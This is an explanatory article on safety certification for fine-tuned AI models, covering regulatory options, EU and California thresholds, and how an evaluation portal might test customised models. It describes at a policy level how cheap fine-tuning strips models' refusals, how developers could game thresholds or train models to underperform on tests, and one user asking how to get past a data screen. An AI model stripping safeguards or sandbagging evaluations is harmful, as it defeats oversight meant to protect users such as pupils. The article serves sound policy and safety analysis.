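# Safety certification for fine-tuned and custom AI models

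## Customised AI models and the ways to regulate them

Safety certification for customised AI models is a form of regulation in which a government body or an independent organisation tests whether a model built by one company and altered by another meets a safety standard. In most countries it is only a proposal. Many customised models already exist, because adapting an existing model costs a small fraction of what it costs to build one.

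### Foundation models, weights and fine-tuning

A foundation model is an AI model trained on broad data so that people can adapt it to many tasks. OpenAI's GPT models, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama are examples. Training sets the model's weights, a very large collection of numbers that determine how the model turns an input, such as a pupil's question, into an output. Before release, makers usually train the model further to refuse dangerous requests. These refusals depend on the same weights as the model's other behaviour, so a later change to the weights can alter them, intentionally or not.

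Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model, usually on a much smaller and more specific dataset. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites an earlier estimate that fine-tuning typically costs less than 1% as much as the original training. The paper calls the organisation that built the foundation model the upstream developer, and anyone who modifies another organisation's model a downstream developer. Its definition of a modification also includes changes that leave the weights alone, such as giving the model a search engine or writing software that lets it act as an agent. A modification can raise risk by weakening the model's refusals or by making the model better at something harmful.

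Nobody has a good count of downstream developers. Williams and colleagues put the number in the thousands, and note that Hugging Face, a public library of downloadable models, reportedly hosted more than 900,000 models, many apparently modified versions of others. Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service grew from about 1,000 client organisations to more than 18,000 during 2023. The Azure figure includes every client, whether or not they used the option to modify models, so it overstates the number of downstream developers.

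### Two routes to a customised model

A downstream developer can fine-tune a model through the supplier's service. The developer uploads training examples, the supplier runs the training, and the weights never leave the supplier's computers. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (2026) describes how the supplier hosts the finished model and charges one fee for the fine-tuning and another each time the developer uses the result. *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-tuning* (Henderson, Qi and colleagues, 2024) reports that by January 2024 OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Anthropic and Amazon all offered customers some means of fine-tuning or had announced plans to.

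The alternative is to download the weights of an open model and train them on one's own or rented machines, which can be done without the upstream developer's knowledge. Often the downloaded model is already someone else's fine-tune. *Safety Direction Adapter* (2026) describes how an organisation that obtains such a model must decide whether to deploy, block or patch it, with an incomplete account of how the previous developer trained it.

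A supplier keeps far more control when customers fine-tune a model through its service than when they download the model, but this does not guarantee a safer result. Henderson and colleagues found that fine-tuning could remove safeguards from a closed model through such a service as easily and cheaply as from a downloadable one.

### A tutoring app, from supplier to pupil

The same policy brief gives the example of a customer who fine-tunes a model for a school app without realising that the tuning also removed safety measures. The customer might be a small company making a mathematics tutor for eleven-year-olds. It chooses a foundation model, collects a few thousand transcripts of good lessons, and fine-tunes the model to give hints instead of answers. It adds a standing instruction to stick to mathematics and a filter for bad language. A school buys the app. A pupil asks it about fractions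 and then, out of boredom, asks an unrelated question that the original model would have refused. Somebody should have checked beforehand whether the tutor would still refuse it.

What each party can see and change depends on the route that the company took.

| Party | If the company used the supplier's service | If the company downloaded the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Upstream developer | Holds the weights, can screen the training examples and monitor use, can cut off access | Knows what it released, but normally sees neither the fine-tuning nor the app, and cannot recall copies |
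| Tutoring company | Chooses the examples, instructions and filters, but can test the model only by sending it inputs and reading the outputs | Chooses the same things, and can also inspect and change every weight |
| School | Sees the app and whatever paperwork the company supplies | The same |
| Pupil | Sees the answers | The same |

No party has all the relevant information. The company knows its lessons and its pupils but had no part in the original safety training. Henderson and colleagues found that most suppliers kept the details of their safeguards private, which makes it hard for a customer to restore them after fine-tuning. The upstream developer knows how it trained the refusals but cannot predict every change that thousands of customers will make. The school, which has to answer to parents, has the least information.

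### Who judges, and when

Certification, self-certification and liability differ in who judges whether the model is safe and in whether that judgement comes before or after harm.

Under certification, a body other than the developer assesses the model before any harm occurs. The tutoring company would submit its model to a certifier, perhaps through an evaluation portal, a service that runs standard safety tests and returns a decision. If the model passed, the certificate would state that this specific model met a particular standard when tested. Under self-certification, the company itself declares before any harm occurs that its model meets the standard, and the school has to take its word. Under liability, if a pupil is harmed and the family sues, a court decides whether the company took reasonable care. The prospect of a lawsuit may make the company more careful beforehand, but nobody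 checks whether it does.

Some providers of fine-tuning services already check a customer's fine-tuned model before the customer may deploy it. The check takes place before any harm occurs, and the provider carries it out rather than the downstream developer, but the provider earns fees from the customer it is checking. Governments can also combine these arrangements, for instance through a safe harbour, which gives a certified company some protection from lawsuits or penalties.

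### Three policy options

Williams and colleagues, who write mainly about the EU and the UK, compare three options for which party the law should apply to, a broader question than whether to certify.

One option is to regulate downstream developers directly. The tutoring company might have to register with an authority, update the model's documentation, test the modified model, repair weakened safeguards or report incidents. A regulator could then act against whoever made the risky change without waiting for the upstream developer to act, and a well-meaning company would learn what the law expects of it. EU law already does this in part. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026) explains that a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk AI system becomes its provider in law. The AI Act's duties on declaring and maintaining a system's accuracy, however, will not apply before December 2027.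 Most certification proposals also belong under this option, since the downstream developer would have to obtain the certificate. Certification is more demanding than most of the duties that Williams and colleagues list, which leave the testing to the developer.

They object that the compliance costs of direct regulation would fall hardest on small firms. Some would leave the market, and others would ignore the rules and expect not to be caught. A regulator with thousands more companies to supervise would have less time for each, and there may not be enough experts to prepare or review serious safety arguments for them all. A downstream developer may also be unable to comply. The tutoring company could weaken the model's refusals without knowing it, and would have limited ways to repair them if it used the supplier's service.

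Regulating upstream developers would put the burden on a few well-resourced companies. The law could require them to test how their models behave after likely modifications, vet customers, watch for prohibited fine-tuning and revoke access, or leave a safety margin for changes that customers will probably make. In an example from Williams and colleagues, a supplier must block, or check more closely, any fine-tuning that uses more than 10% of the computing power of the original training. Many suppliers claim to do some of these things already, and the law would make the others do them too. This approach would work less well for open models, because a company that has published its weights can monitor and revoke very little. If a supplier's precautions failed, the regulator might not be able to act against the tutoring company. Suppliers might also respond by forbidding customisation outright,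 or by storing customers' chat logs for long periods to prove that they were monitoring them. If the rules bind only the main business, a supplier could set up a subsidiary to do the forbidden fine-tuning.

The remaining option adds no new regulation. Governments would clarify how tort law, the law under which people sue for harm, applies to modified models, or would publish voluntary guidance. Tort law can deal with risks that no legislator foresaw, and it burdens only those whose products cause harm. But an injured pupil's family would have to show that somebody along the chain failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the injury, even though the companies hold nearly all the relevant information. Guidance is quick to issue, and governments can use it to try out requirements before making them compulsory. It may also influence what a court regards as reasonable care. But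 uptake is a problem because many downstream developers are small and few have to read it.

### What Williams and colleagues recommend

The three options are compatible, and Williams and colleagues recommend an order for adopting them. At the very least, governments should issue voluntary guidance to both upstream and downstream developers. When governments regulate upstream developers, they should require them to account for likely modifications. They should monitor the field first, and regulate downstream developers directly only if harms from modified models persist despite the other measures. Even then, the rules should be narrow. Under the scheme Williams and colleagues sketch, a downstream developer would have duties only if it had modified a regulated model and had either knowingly altered the safeguards significantly or had other reason to suspect an unacceptable risk. It would then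 have to register and show either that the risk had not risen to an unacceptable level or that it had contained the risk.

The evidence on harm gives this cautious position some support. The authors say that verifiable cases of downstream developers causing concrete harm are "surprisingly scarce", and suggest that this is because it is difficult to trace a harm back to a modification. But if investigators cannot usually tell whether a modified model was responsible, a plan to wait for harms to accumulate before regulating may lead to regulation that comes late or not at all.

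The sketched scheme has another gap. A company that unknowingly weakened the tutoring app's refusals, perhaps with no reason to suspect anything, would probably have no duties under it. The school would be relying on the supplier's precautions and on voluntary guidance. Whether that is acceptable depends on the purpose of regulation. If the aim is to prevent catastrophic misuse of the most capable models, leaving the tutoring company out is sensible. The case for testing before deployment is stronger if regulation is meant to protect against ordinary accidents in schools and clinics.

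### Where the proposals came from

Calls to test customised models grew out of earlier discussions about licensing powerful AI the way governments license medicines and about the fragility of safety training. Williams and colleagues list several works that had already suggested extra measures for modified models. They include Stein and Dunlop's *Safe before Sale* (2023), for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024), whose title refers to the US food and medicines regulator.

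The fine-tuning experiments made the subject urgent, but the researchers who ran them made fairly modest recommendations. Henderson and colleagues wanted suppliers to warn customers that safeguards may not survive fine-tuning, and to share the tools for restoring them. They did not propose a certifier. NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, came closer to compulsory testing when it recommended that the federal government define a set of foundation models that should undergo tests before anyone makes their weights widely available.

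Governments built their testing capacity around the original foundation models. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Under the radar* (2024) describes how the US and UK governments obtained voluntary commitments from major companies to let new national safety institutes evaluate their foundation models, while France, Canada, Japan and Singapore set up institutes with similar mandates. Proposals from 2026 aim to extend testing to downstream developers or make it more independent. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) proposes a voluntary "Safety Card" that asks downstream developers to re-test after any fine-tuning, at least by spot-checking key scenarios. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026) calls for a body to accredit and fund independent evaluators, arguing that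 safety claims still rest on tests that AI companies run themselves or commission from firms they choose.

### Does any government run an evaluation portal?

As of December 2026, there appears to be no general government portal that accepts customised models, tests them for safety and decides whether their developers may deploy them. The closest schemes in the United States, the United Kingdom, South Korea and Taiwan each lack at least one of these functions. China has a compulsory filing system that covers some fine-tuned models, but it works differently. It is less certain whether Singapore, India or Japan has such a portal.

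In the United States, the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation tests models under voluntary agreements with large developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and concentrates on national security risks (Tech Policy Press, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). In August 2026, the White House completed another voluntary framework, which covers the hacking abilities of advanced models (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). New York State plans to have its own research centre test AI companies' models (Shanklin, 2026, *New York will independently test AI models*). A small tutoring company could not send its model to any of these programmes for a safety decision.

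In July 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) launched the Artificial Intelligence Technology Evaluation (AITE), which tests voluntarily submitted models on data their developers have never seen. Anyone who accepts the rules may submit a model, and NIST (2026) promises to test submissions in order of arrival as capacity allows. However, the programme began with results from a single model and will accept very few others in its initial phase. Its first tasks measure how well models analyse images in quantum science, genomics and public safety, not whether the models are safe. NIST's *FAQs* state that the agency does not approve or endorse any product it tests, so developers receive a place on a public leaderboard but no certificate.

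The British and South Korean governments have chosen to support other certifiers. The *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), published by the UK's technology department, DSIT, under the previous government, set out ways to encourage a private market in AI testing. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on January 22, 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act* briefing. Article 30 of the Act provides for "support for verification and certification" of AI safety and trustworthiness, in the text published by KLRI, Korea's legislation research institute.

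Taiwan comes closest to certifying custom models for safety. Its digital ministry opened an AI Evaluation Center in December 2023, starting with language models and offering tests free at first, with charges to follow, according to Euroview's *MODA inaugurates AI evaluation centre* (2023). *人工智慧(AI)產品與系統評測參考指引(草案)* (2024), a draft guideline for evaluating AI products from the ministry's industry agency, 數位發展部數位產業署, describes software that connects to a submitted model, sends it questions automatically and scores the answers. The guideline names ten qualities to evaluate but sets out tests for only five: accuracy, reliability, security, privacy and fairness. One test checks whether the model can be tricked into ignoring its instructions, and another swaps details such as a person's religion or age to see whether the answer changes.

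*APMIC ACE-1-24B passed the AIEC trustworthy test certification* (mashdigi, 2025) reports an announcement by the Taiwanese company APMIC that its language model had passed the trustworthiness test run by Taiwan's AI evaluation centre (AIEC). MODA, the digital ministry, also has the centre evaluate every model on the government's own AI platform. Testing is voluntary for everyone else under the draft guideline, which covers AI products in general and has no special procedure for fine-tuned models. Taiwan News reports that the centre has assessed 163 language models on their command of traditional Chinese, their understanding of Taiwanese society and their alignment with Taiwan's values. A tutoring app could do well on all three and still answer pupils' questions that it should refuse.

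## Which customised models would have to be tested

A certification scheme needs a rule that decides who must submit a model. The company making the mathematics tutor would have to return to the certifier each time it reworded the app's instructions if the rule covered every modification. A rule that covered only very large modifications would let the company weaken the model's refusals without submitting it for certification.

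No government outside China, which has its own filing system, appears to have written a rule on which customised models must be tested. The closest law is in the EU, where one rule for models and another for finished systems determine when a company that modifies someone else's AI takes over its maker's legal duties. Those duties do not necessarily include an outside test, but a certification scheme would similarly have to define which modifications make a company responsible for certification. California's legislature passed a different rule in 2024, but the governor vetoed it.

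### Six possible triggers

Williams and colleagues suggest that a good criterion should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and not cover too many developers. They list the strengths and weaknesses of more than a dozen possible criteria. The table draws on that list and adds intended use, the EU's main trigger for finished systems. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or modify a model.

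| Trigger | Does it track risk? | Is it easy to measure? | Is it easy to game? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the change | Poorly for lost safeguards, better for added abilities | Fairly easy | Yes, by stopping just below the limit or training more efficiently |
| Training data | Amount: poorly. Type: better | Amount: easy. Type: hard to classify | Amount: yes. Type: less so |
| Altered safeguards | Well | Easy if deliberate, otherwise only by testing | Yes, by pleading ignorance |
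| Measured capability | Well for some risks | Only by testing the finished model | Somewhat, by training the model to do badly on the test |
| Developer's size | Poorly | Easy | Yes, through small subsidiaries |
| Intended use | Well for accidents, poorly for deliberate misuse | Easy to declare, hard to settle at the edges | Yes, by choosing the wording |

A developer can usually find the amount of compute and data in its own records, but these figures measure the effort behind a change, not its effect. The type of data is more informative about the effect. For example, a regulator could require a test of any model that a developer fine-tunes on material about biological weapons. Someone would then have to decide which biology counts as weapons-related.

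Williams and colleagues rate changes to safety features as relatively easy to measure. That is true when a developer switches off a filter, but the tutoring company's lesson transcripts may have weakened its model's refusals as a side effect, and nobody would know without testing the model. If the requirement depended on capability, a developer would likewise find out whether it had to submit its model only after finishing and evaluating it. Many developers already run general capability tests, however, so the extra work might be small.

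A threshold based on firm size would apply to those who can afford the tests, but it would cover a bank that makes its chatbot more polite and exempt a student who removes the refusals from a downloaded model and publishes the result. Intended use is a better guide to how much harm an error could do. A mathematics tutor and a tool that ranks job applicants could run on identical weights and still need quite different tests. But a rule based on intended use would miss someone who wants help with a weapon, because they will not declare that purpose.

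### The one-third guideline

The EU's AI Act places duties on the provider of a "general-purpose AI model", roughly its term for a foundation model. The provider is whoever puts the model on the EU market under their own name. Under the Act, fine-tuning can turn one model into a new one, but the Act does not define which modifications do so, as the law firm Orrick explains in *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025). In July 2025, the European Commission tried to fill this gap with its *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models*.

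A company that modifies a model becomes its provider, in the Commission's reading, only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk (the risk of large-scale harm from the most advanced models). The indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that went into the original model.

The Commission chose a share rather than a fixed amount because the same modification takes more compute on a larger model. Training on the same thousand documents takes about ten times as many operations if the model has ten times as many weights. A fixed limit would treat people who modify large models more harshly. The Commission also expects modifications above the threshold to change the model enough that regulators and customers need new documentation, and to use enough new data to raise copyright questions. For models with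 systemic risk, it argues that the original provider could not reasonably foresee the effects of so large a change.

Downstream developers often do not know how much compute the original training took. If they cannot estimate it, the Commission replaces the usual threshold, a third of that compute, with a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. The replacement will usually be lower than a third of the true figure, because the EU uses 10²⁵ and 10²³ as its markers for systemic risk and for general-purpose models. A developer that lacks the information is therefore more likely to be covered, which gives it a reason to ask the supplier.

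A modifier that crosses the threshold must document only its own change, summarise the new training data and adopt a copyright policy for that data. If the original model carried systemic risk, the modifier must also notify the Commission and meet safety duties such as evaluating the model. It does not have to obtain a certificate. The duties have applied since August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026.

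The Commission concedes that few modifications currently meet the criterion, which it describes as forward-looking. Its *General FAQ* states that modifiers become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Such cases may become more common as developers use more compute for later stages of training. *The regulation of fine-tuning* (Hacker and Holweg, 2025) cites an estimate that these stages may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1.

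It can also be unclear who made the modification. When a customer fine-tunes a model through a supplier's service, the Commission would decide case by case, and control over the weights may be an important factor. A tutoring company that used such a service would never hold the weights, so the supplier might count as the modifier regardless of how much compute the fine-tuning used.

### What a third means for a small fine-tune

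Suppose the tutoring company instead downloads a model with 70 billion weights and fine-tunes all of them on 4,000 lesson transcripts. Each transcript contains about 2,500 tokens, which are words or parts of words, so the total is 10 million. The Commission gives a standard approximation for large language models:

compute ≈ 6 × number of weights × number of training tokens

The 6 is there because processing a token takes about two operations per weight, and working out how to adjust the weights takes about four more. For the tutor, the formula gives:

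6 × 70 billion × 10 million = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ operations

If the original training took 10²⁵ operations, a third of that is about 3.3 × 10²⁴, roughly 800,000 times what the company used. By the same formula, the original model trained on about 24 trillion tokens. The number of weights is the same in both calculations, so the company would need a third as many tokens, about 8 trillion tokens of lessons, to reach a third of the original compute. Even the lowest substitute threshold, a third of 10²³ operations, is about 8,000 times the company's compute.

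The margins are so wide that errors in the estimate hardly matter. The Commission accepts an error of up to 30%. Even if the company trained on its transcripts three times instead of once, it would still need more than 250,000 times as much compute to reach a third of 10²⁵.

Now suppose another developer trains the same model on 10 million tokens of dangerous questions with obliging answers. This takes the same compute as the tutoring company's training, so no compute threshold can separate the two developers. Far fewer tokens might be enough, since small datasets can weaken a model's refusals. To cover this developer, a regulator would have to lower the threshold from a third of the original compute to about one part in 2.4 million, which would also cover the tutoring company and practically everyone else who fine-tunes a large model. The one-third guideline may be a reasonable way to identify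 modifications that add major new abilities, but it is no use for finding models that have lost their safeguards through a small amount of training.

### California's rule for derivatives

California's legislature chose a fixed threshold in Senate Bill 1047, which it passed in August 2024. The bill initially covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million to train. A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one only if it used at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The tutoring company would have needed about seven million times the compute it used to reach that number of operations.

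Below that threshold, the bill treated the fine-tuned model as a derivative and left the main duties with the original developer. The developer would have had to take reasonable care to prevent its model and any derivatives from creating an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or comparable harm. It would also have had to consider in advance how others might modify the model and, from 2026, hire an outside auditor every year. The bill therefore addressed cheap fine-tuning that removed safeguards by regulating the company that built the model rather than the person who altered it.

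The bill's drawback was that it made the original developer answer for changes it might never see. Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist at Stanford, objected that the bill would harm open-source development. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing in his veto message that smaller, specialised models might be as dangerous as the largest ones. He also criticised the bill for ignoring whether a system was deployed in a high-risk setting, which amounts to an argument for deciding which models to test by how they are used.

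### Article 25 and intended use

The EU has such a trigger for finished AI systems, and it does not depend on compute. Under the AI Act, a system is high-risk if its purpose is on a list covering areas such as education, employment and law enforcement, or if it serves as a safety component in certain regulated products. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a high-risk purpose.

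A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. The assessment checks whether a system meets those requirements, and providers of listed systems mostly carry it out themselves.

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026), a paper for the think tank CERRE, gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department then uses it to assess existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses video. Schnurr considers this likely to be a substantial modification. Smaller changes, such as retraining the system on the past year's applications or lowering the cut-off for the shortlist,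 are harder to classify, although either could change who gets an interview.

Whether a customised model would have to be reassessed depends on which changes the original assessment anticipated. As Schnurr points out, providers can therefore choose strategically how broadly to define the assessment's scope. A provider that does more work at the start can spare its customers later reassessments, but a broad enough description could make almost any later change count as planned. In June 2026 the Commission was still preparing guidelines on which changes require reassessment.

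A model's purpose can change without any technical change to the model. In another of Schnurr's examples, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system by writing software that sends CVs to a general chatbot and returns a ranked shortlist. Hacker and Holweg think that a personnel department becomes a provider as soon as it uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates, even if staff check the results by hand. Schnurr finds the position less clear when staff rank candidates themselves and use a general assistant only to summarise or compare CVs, and warns that a low threshold could turn many ordinary users into providers.

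The high-risk list for education includes systems that evaluate learning outcomes. The tutoring app would probably be outside it if it only gave hints. If the app also marked pupils' answers and used the marks to choose the next lesson, it would probably be high-risk, even though its weights would be the same and it would be just as likely to answer dangerous questions. A general chatbot that never refuses a request would normally be outside the list.

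### What changed in 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), the "AI Omnibus", amended the Act in July 2026 and postponed the high-risk duties that a company can acquire under Article 25. For systems on the high-risk list, including those for education, the date moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, the National Law Review reports. For systems inside regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028, according to Leaseurope, a leasing industry association. A company that turned a chatbot into a CV-ranking tool in December 2026 would have about a year before these duties applied. The duties connected with the one-third guideline already apply.

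The amendment also clarified what the original provider must give a company that takes over its role. According to the Steptoe law firm's briefing *EU AI Act amendments enter into force*, the original provider must supply technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give targeted access for testing. This would help a company that cannot otherwise tell how its changes have affected the system. But the duty does not apply if the original provider has expressly specified that nobody may change the system into a high-risk one, and providers may well add that condition to their terms routinely.

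The European Union narrowed the high-risk category as well, by excluding from the definition of a safety component any system that serves only functions such as convenience, user assistance or performance optimisation. It also banned the marketing of any AI system that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards and foreseeably and reproducibly generates child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. A company that fine-tuned the safeguards out of an image model and sold a system built on it could therefore break the law regardless of how much compute it had used or what purpose it declared. The ban covers only these kinds of content, so it would not apply to, for example, a chatbot that gives instructions for making weapons.

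### Hacker and Holweg's hybrid test

Hacker and Holweg describe a case that both EU thresholds can miss. Someone fine-tunes an advanced model on hate speech from the message board 4chan and produces a hateful chatbot. The modifier does not become the provider of a new model if the training uses little compute, and a chatbot is not a high-risk system. The original provider did not make the change and may not know about it. To close the gap, they would apply Article 25 to models by analogy, although its wording on substantial modification covers only high-risk systems. They accept that only the EU's Court of Justice can settle whether this reading is correct.

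They considered treating every fine-tuned model as substantially modified until tests showed otherwise, but thought this would burden companies that lack the means to run the tests. Their proposed "compute and consequence scanning" test keeps the one-third threshold, but a modifier would also become a provider if a scan revealed a major risk from its modification, however little compute it had used. In the scan, each modifier would work through what could go wrong because of its change. The method comes from failure mode and effects analysis, in which engineers list possible failures and rank them by severity, likelihood and how hard they are to detect.

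In one of Hacker and Holweg's worked cases, a developer fine-tunes a model on news reports, and the model then falsely accuses a real person of a crime. They would treat the developer as a provider, because a scan would have shown the danger of training on reports about named people. They would usually do the same if a chatbot gave suicidal advice because its developers had left psychological warning signs out of its training, or if someone altered the weights to disable refusals.

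The test also covers changes that involve no training. Letting a model search an ordinary company archive would not usually make the modifier a provider, but letting it search the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would. Letting an industrial assistant rely on an outdated maintenance manual would not, even though a worker could die as a result. Hacker and Holweg regard the outdated manual as a fault in the surrounding system, and would leave it to liability law and the rules for high-risk systems.

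This test follows risk more closely than compute does, but it is harder to apply consistently. Two companies could scan the same change and disagree about whether the risk was major, and both would have a reason to decide that it was not. The test could also miss accidental damage. Hacker and Holweg say that fine-tuning on well-curated industrial data generally raises no major concerns, and a scan of the tutoring company's transcripts would presumably reach the same conclusion. But they acknowledge that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour significantly and unexpectedly. A company has to compare the model's behaviour before and after the change to find such effects, because a list of expected effects would not include them.

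### The scope test of Williams and colleagues

Williams and colleagues sketch a scheme for directly regulating downstream developers, which covers only modifications of models that the law already regulates. A developer that modifies such a model has duties if it knowingly made significant changes to the safeguards or had another reason to suspect an unacceptable risk.

Regulators could specify what counts as such a reason, for example a warning from the upstream developer, a marked improvement at tasks used in high-risk fields, or heavy use of compute. For compute, Williams and colleagues suggest that the limit might start as high as 10% of the threshold that brings the original model under regulation. If that threshold were 10²⁵ operations, the limit would be 10²⁴, about 240,000 times the tutoring company's compute. Because developers may struggle to calculate their compute, Williams and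 colleagues suggest the amount of fine-tuning data as an alternative. They would also allow an exemption if the upstream developer had shown that the model could not pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.

Under this scheme, anyone who deliberately removed a regulated model's safeguards would have duties, however little compute the removal took. That is a clear advantage over the one-third guideline. But a regulator might have to prove what the developer knew. The scheme could also discourage testing, because a company that tests its model and finds weaker refusals has reason to believe that something is wrong, and so acquires duties it might have avoided by not testing.

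As Williams and colleagues explain, a company that modifies a certified aircraft in the US or EU must test and document how the change affects the whole aircraft to obtain a supplemental certificate. Aviation regulators distinguish minor changes from major ones by their effect on properties such as weight, balance and structural strength. For AI, a comparable rule could require every developer that fine-tunes a regulated model to run the original and the modified version on the same set of dangerous requests. Only models that had become noticeably worse at refusing, or better at something harmful, would need a full test. The certifier would have to keep some of the requests secret, since a developer could otherwise train its model to refuse only those requests.

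## How an evaluation portal works, from submission to decision

There is no general government portal to study, so the closest working examples are the tests that Microsoft and OpenAI run on models that customers fine-tune on their services. A public portal would be harder to run because it would also have to handle models that developers trained elsewhere.

### What the developer submits

A certifier needs to know exactly what it is certifying. The tutoring company would have to name the foundation model and its version, describe the fine-tuning, and supply the app's standing instructions and word filter. It would also have to state who will use the app and for what.

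If the company downloaded its model, it can submit the weights as well. The certifier can then calculate a digital fingerprint of the file, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single weight, and record it on the certificate. An inspector could later use it to check whether the model in the app is the one that passed. Without this check, the company could submit a cautious model and deploy a different one.

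The certifier might also ask how the company built the app. In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed a review process in which an outsider identifies and interviews the people responsible for each stage of a system's life, grades their work against a list of good practices and recommends improvements. They tried it on a tool that tags documents in a large private firm and one that helps a public agency allocate housing assistance. They found problems specific to each system, which a standard set of test questions could easily miss. But two systems is a small sample, and interviews take up the staff time that an automated portal is supposed to save. A certifier would probably reserve interviews for uses where a mistake could do serious harm.

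### How much access the certifier gets

Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, distinguish four levels of access that an outside evaluator might have to a model.

| Level | What the certifier can reach | What it can test |
|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Inputs and outputs only | Whether the model answers dangerous requests, resists tricks and copes with unfamiliar subjects |
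| Grey-box | Some internal signals, such as the probability of each possible next word | Also whether certain phrases set off unusual behaviour, and which parts of an input most affect the answer |
| De facto white-box | Can run any process on the model but cannot copy the weights | Nearly everything that full access allows |
| White-box | Everything, including the weights | Also how particular circuits inside the model produce an answer |

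Outside evaluators usually get only black-box access. Tlaie and Farrell compare this to doing biology without a microscope, which is a little harsh, because a good black-box test shows what a model does under pressure, and for a mathematics tutor that is most of what a school needs to know. Deeper access matters more when someone may have hidden a behaviour that ordinary questions do not reveal. Researchers are developing tools for such cases that need more than a model's inputs and outputs. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes "introspection adapters", which train a model to report what it learned during fine-tuning, and "activation oracles", language models that answer questions about their own internal signals.

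Deeper access also creates a security problem, because a portal that stored the weights of thousands of models would attract thieves. Tlaie and Farrell would prefer evaluators to work on the developer's premises, but they think this isn't feasible for now. For remote tests, they recommend confidentiality agreements and technical protections such as secure enclaves, which are sealed areas of a processor that even the machine's operator cannot read.

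### When the developer has no weights to submit

A company that used a supplier's fine-tuning service may be unable to upload its model. Microsoft offers "serverless" deployment, in which it hosts the model and charges for each use. According to Microsoft's *Data, privacy, and security for use of models through the model catalog*, a model that a customer fine-tunes for this kind of deployment "can't be downloaded".

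The company could let the certifier use its account instead, but this would be a poor test. Microsoft filters harmful prompts and answers on its hosted models in real time, so the certifier would partly be testing Microsoft's filter. Microsoft also monitors accounts for recurring harmful content and can limit or suspend a customer's access, so a thorough safety test could look like abuse and, in principle, get the tutoring company suspended.

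The certifier therefore needs the supplier's help. The supplier could open a test connection without the filter, provide the original model for comparison, and confirm that the app still uses the version the certifier tested. It could also run the certifier's tests on its own machines, which would give the certifier de facto white-box access without moving the weights. The amended AI Act's duty to give targeted access for testing does not guarantee this help, because it covers only high-risk systems and the access goes to the company that takes over the provider's role, not to a certifier.

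### Screening the training data

Microsoft checks a fine-tuning job before and after training. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)* describes the procedure for GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Before training, software scans the customer's examples for violence, sexual content, hate and unfairness, and self-harm. If it finds content above a set severity, the job fails and the customer receives a message naming the categories. Microsoft does not charge for the failed job. Microsoft sets the thresholds, and customers cannot change them.

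Microsoft runs the evaluations in a private workspace for each customer, in the same geographical area as the customer's service. It does not store training data for the evaluation, and logs only whether the finished model can be deployed. Microsoft also promises not to give OpenAI access to training data. These terms would matter to the tutoring company, whose training data is lesson transcripts. A public portal that collected training data would need terms at least as strict.

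A data screen can reject material needed to build a safety tool. Ayala (2025), in *RAI checks when training a fine-tuned model in Azure AI*, asked on a Microsoft forum how to get past the screen, which had rejected a training file for violence. Ayala's organisation needed the file to build a classifier, a model that sorts content into categories. The organisation already had permission to adjust the filters on its deployed models, but this did not cover the training screen. The question received no answer. This is one customer's account, but the problem is easy to foresee because a classifier cannot learn to recognise violence without violent examples.

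Teaching a model to refuse raises a similar difficulty. A contributor to an OpenAI forum thread, *Fine-tuning job fails after 3 retries during moderation eval refusals_v3*, points out that the training examples must include requests the model should refuse, and OpenAI's initial scan may reject the file because of them. The tutoring company could have the same problem if it tried to repair its model's refusals.

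A screen also misses harmful data, because examples that damage a model's safety often look innocent. *Alignment Forecasting* (2026) studied UltraChat, a collection of chat data that passes OpenAI's fine-tuning filter. The researchers built a system that predicts from training data how a model will misbehave, and used its predictions to decide which examples to remove. They compared this with training on all the data, on half of it, and on what remained after an ordinary AI classifier had removed suspect examples. On a multiple-choice test covering 15 kinds of failure, removing examples with the help of the predictions led to the least misbehaviour in all four models tested, although the ordinary classifier did equally well for one of them. OpenAI's filter had therefore let through examples that a better screen could catch.

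*Follow the Gradient* (2026) describes a different method, which uses each example's gradient, the change that training on it would make to the model's weights, to look for examples that would make the model less safe, whatever their apparent subject. Two examples on unrelated subjects can change the weights in similar ways that no reader would notice. But calculating gradients requires access to the weights, so a certifier with only black-box access could not use this method.

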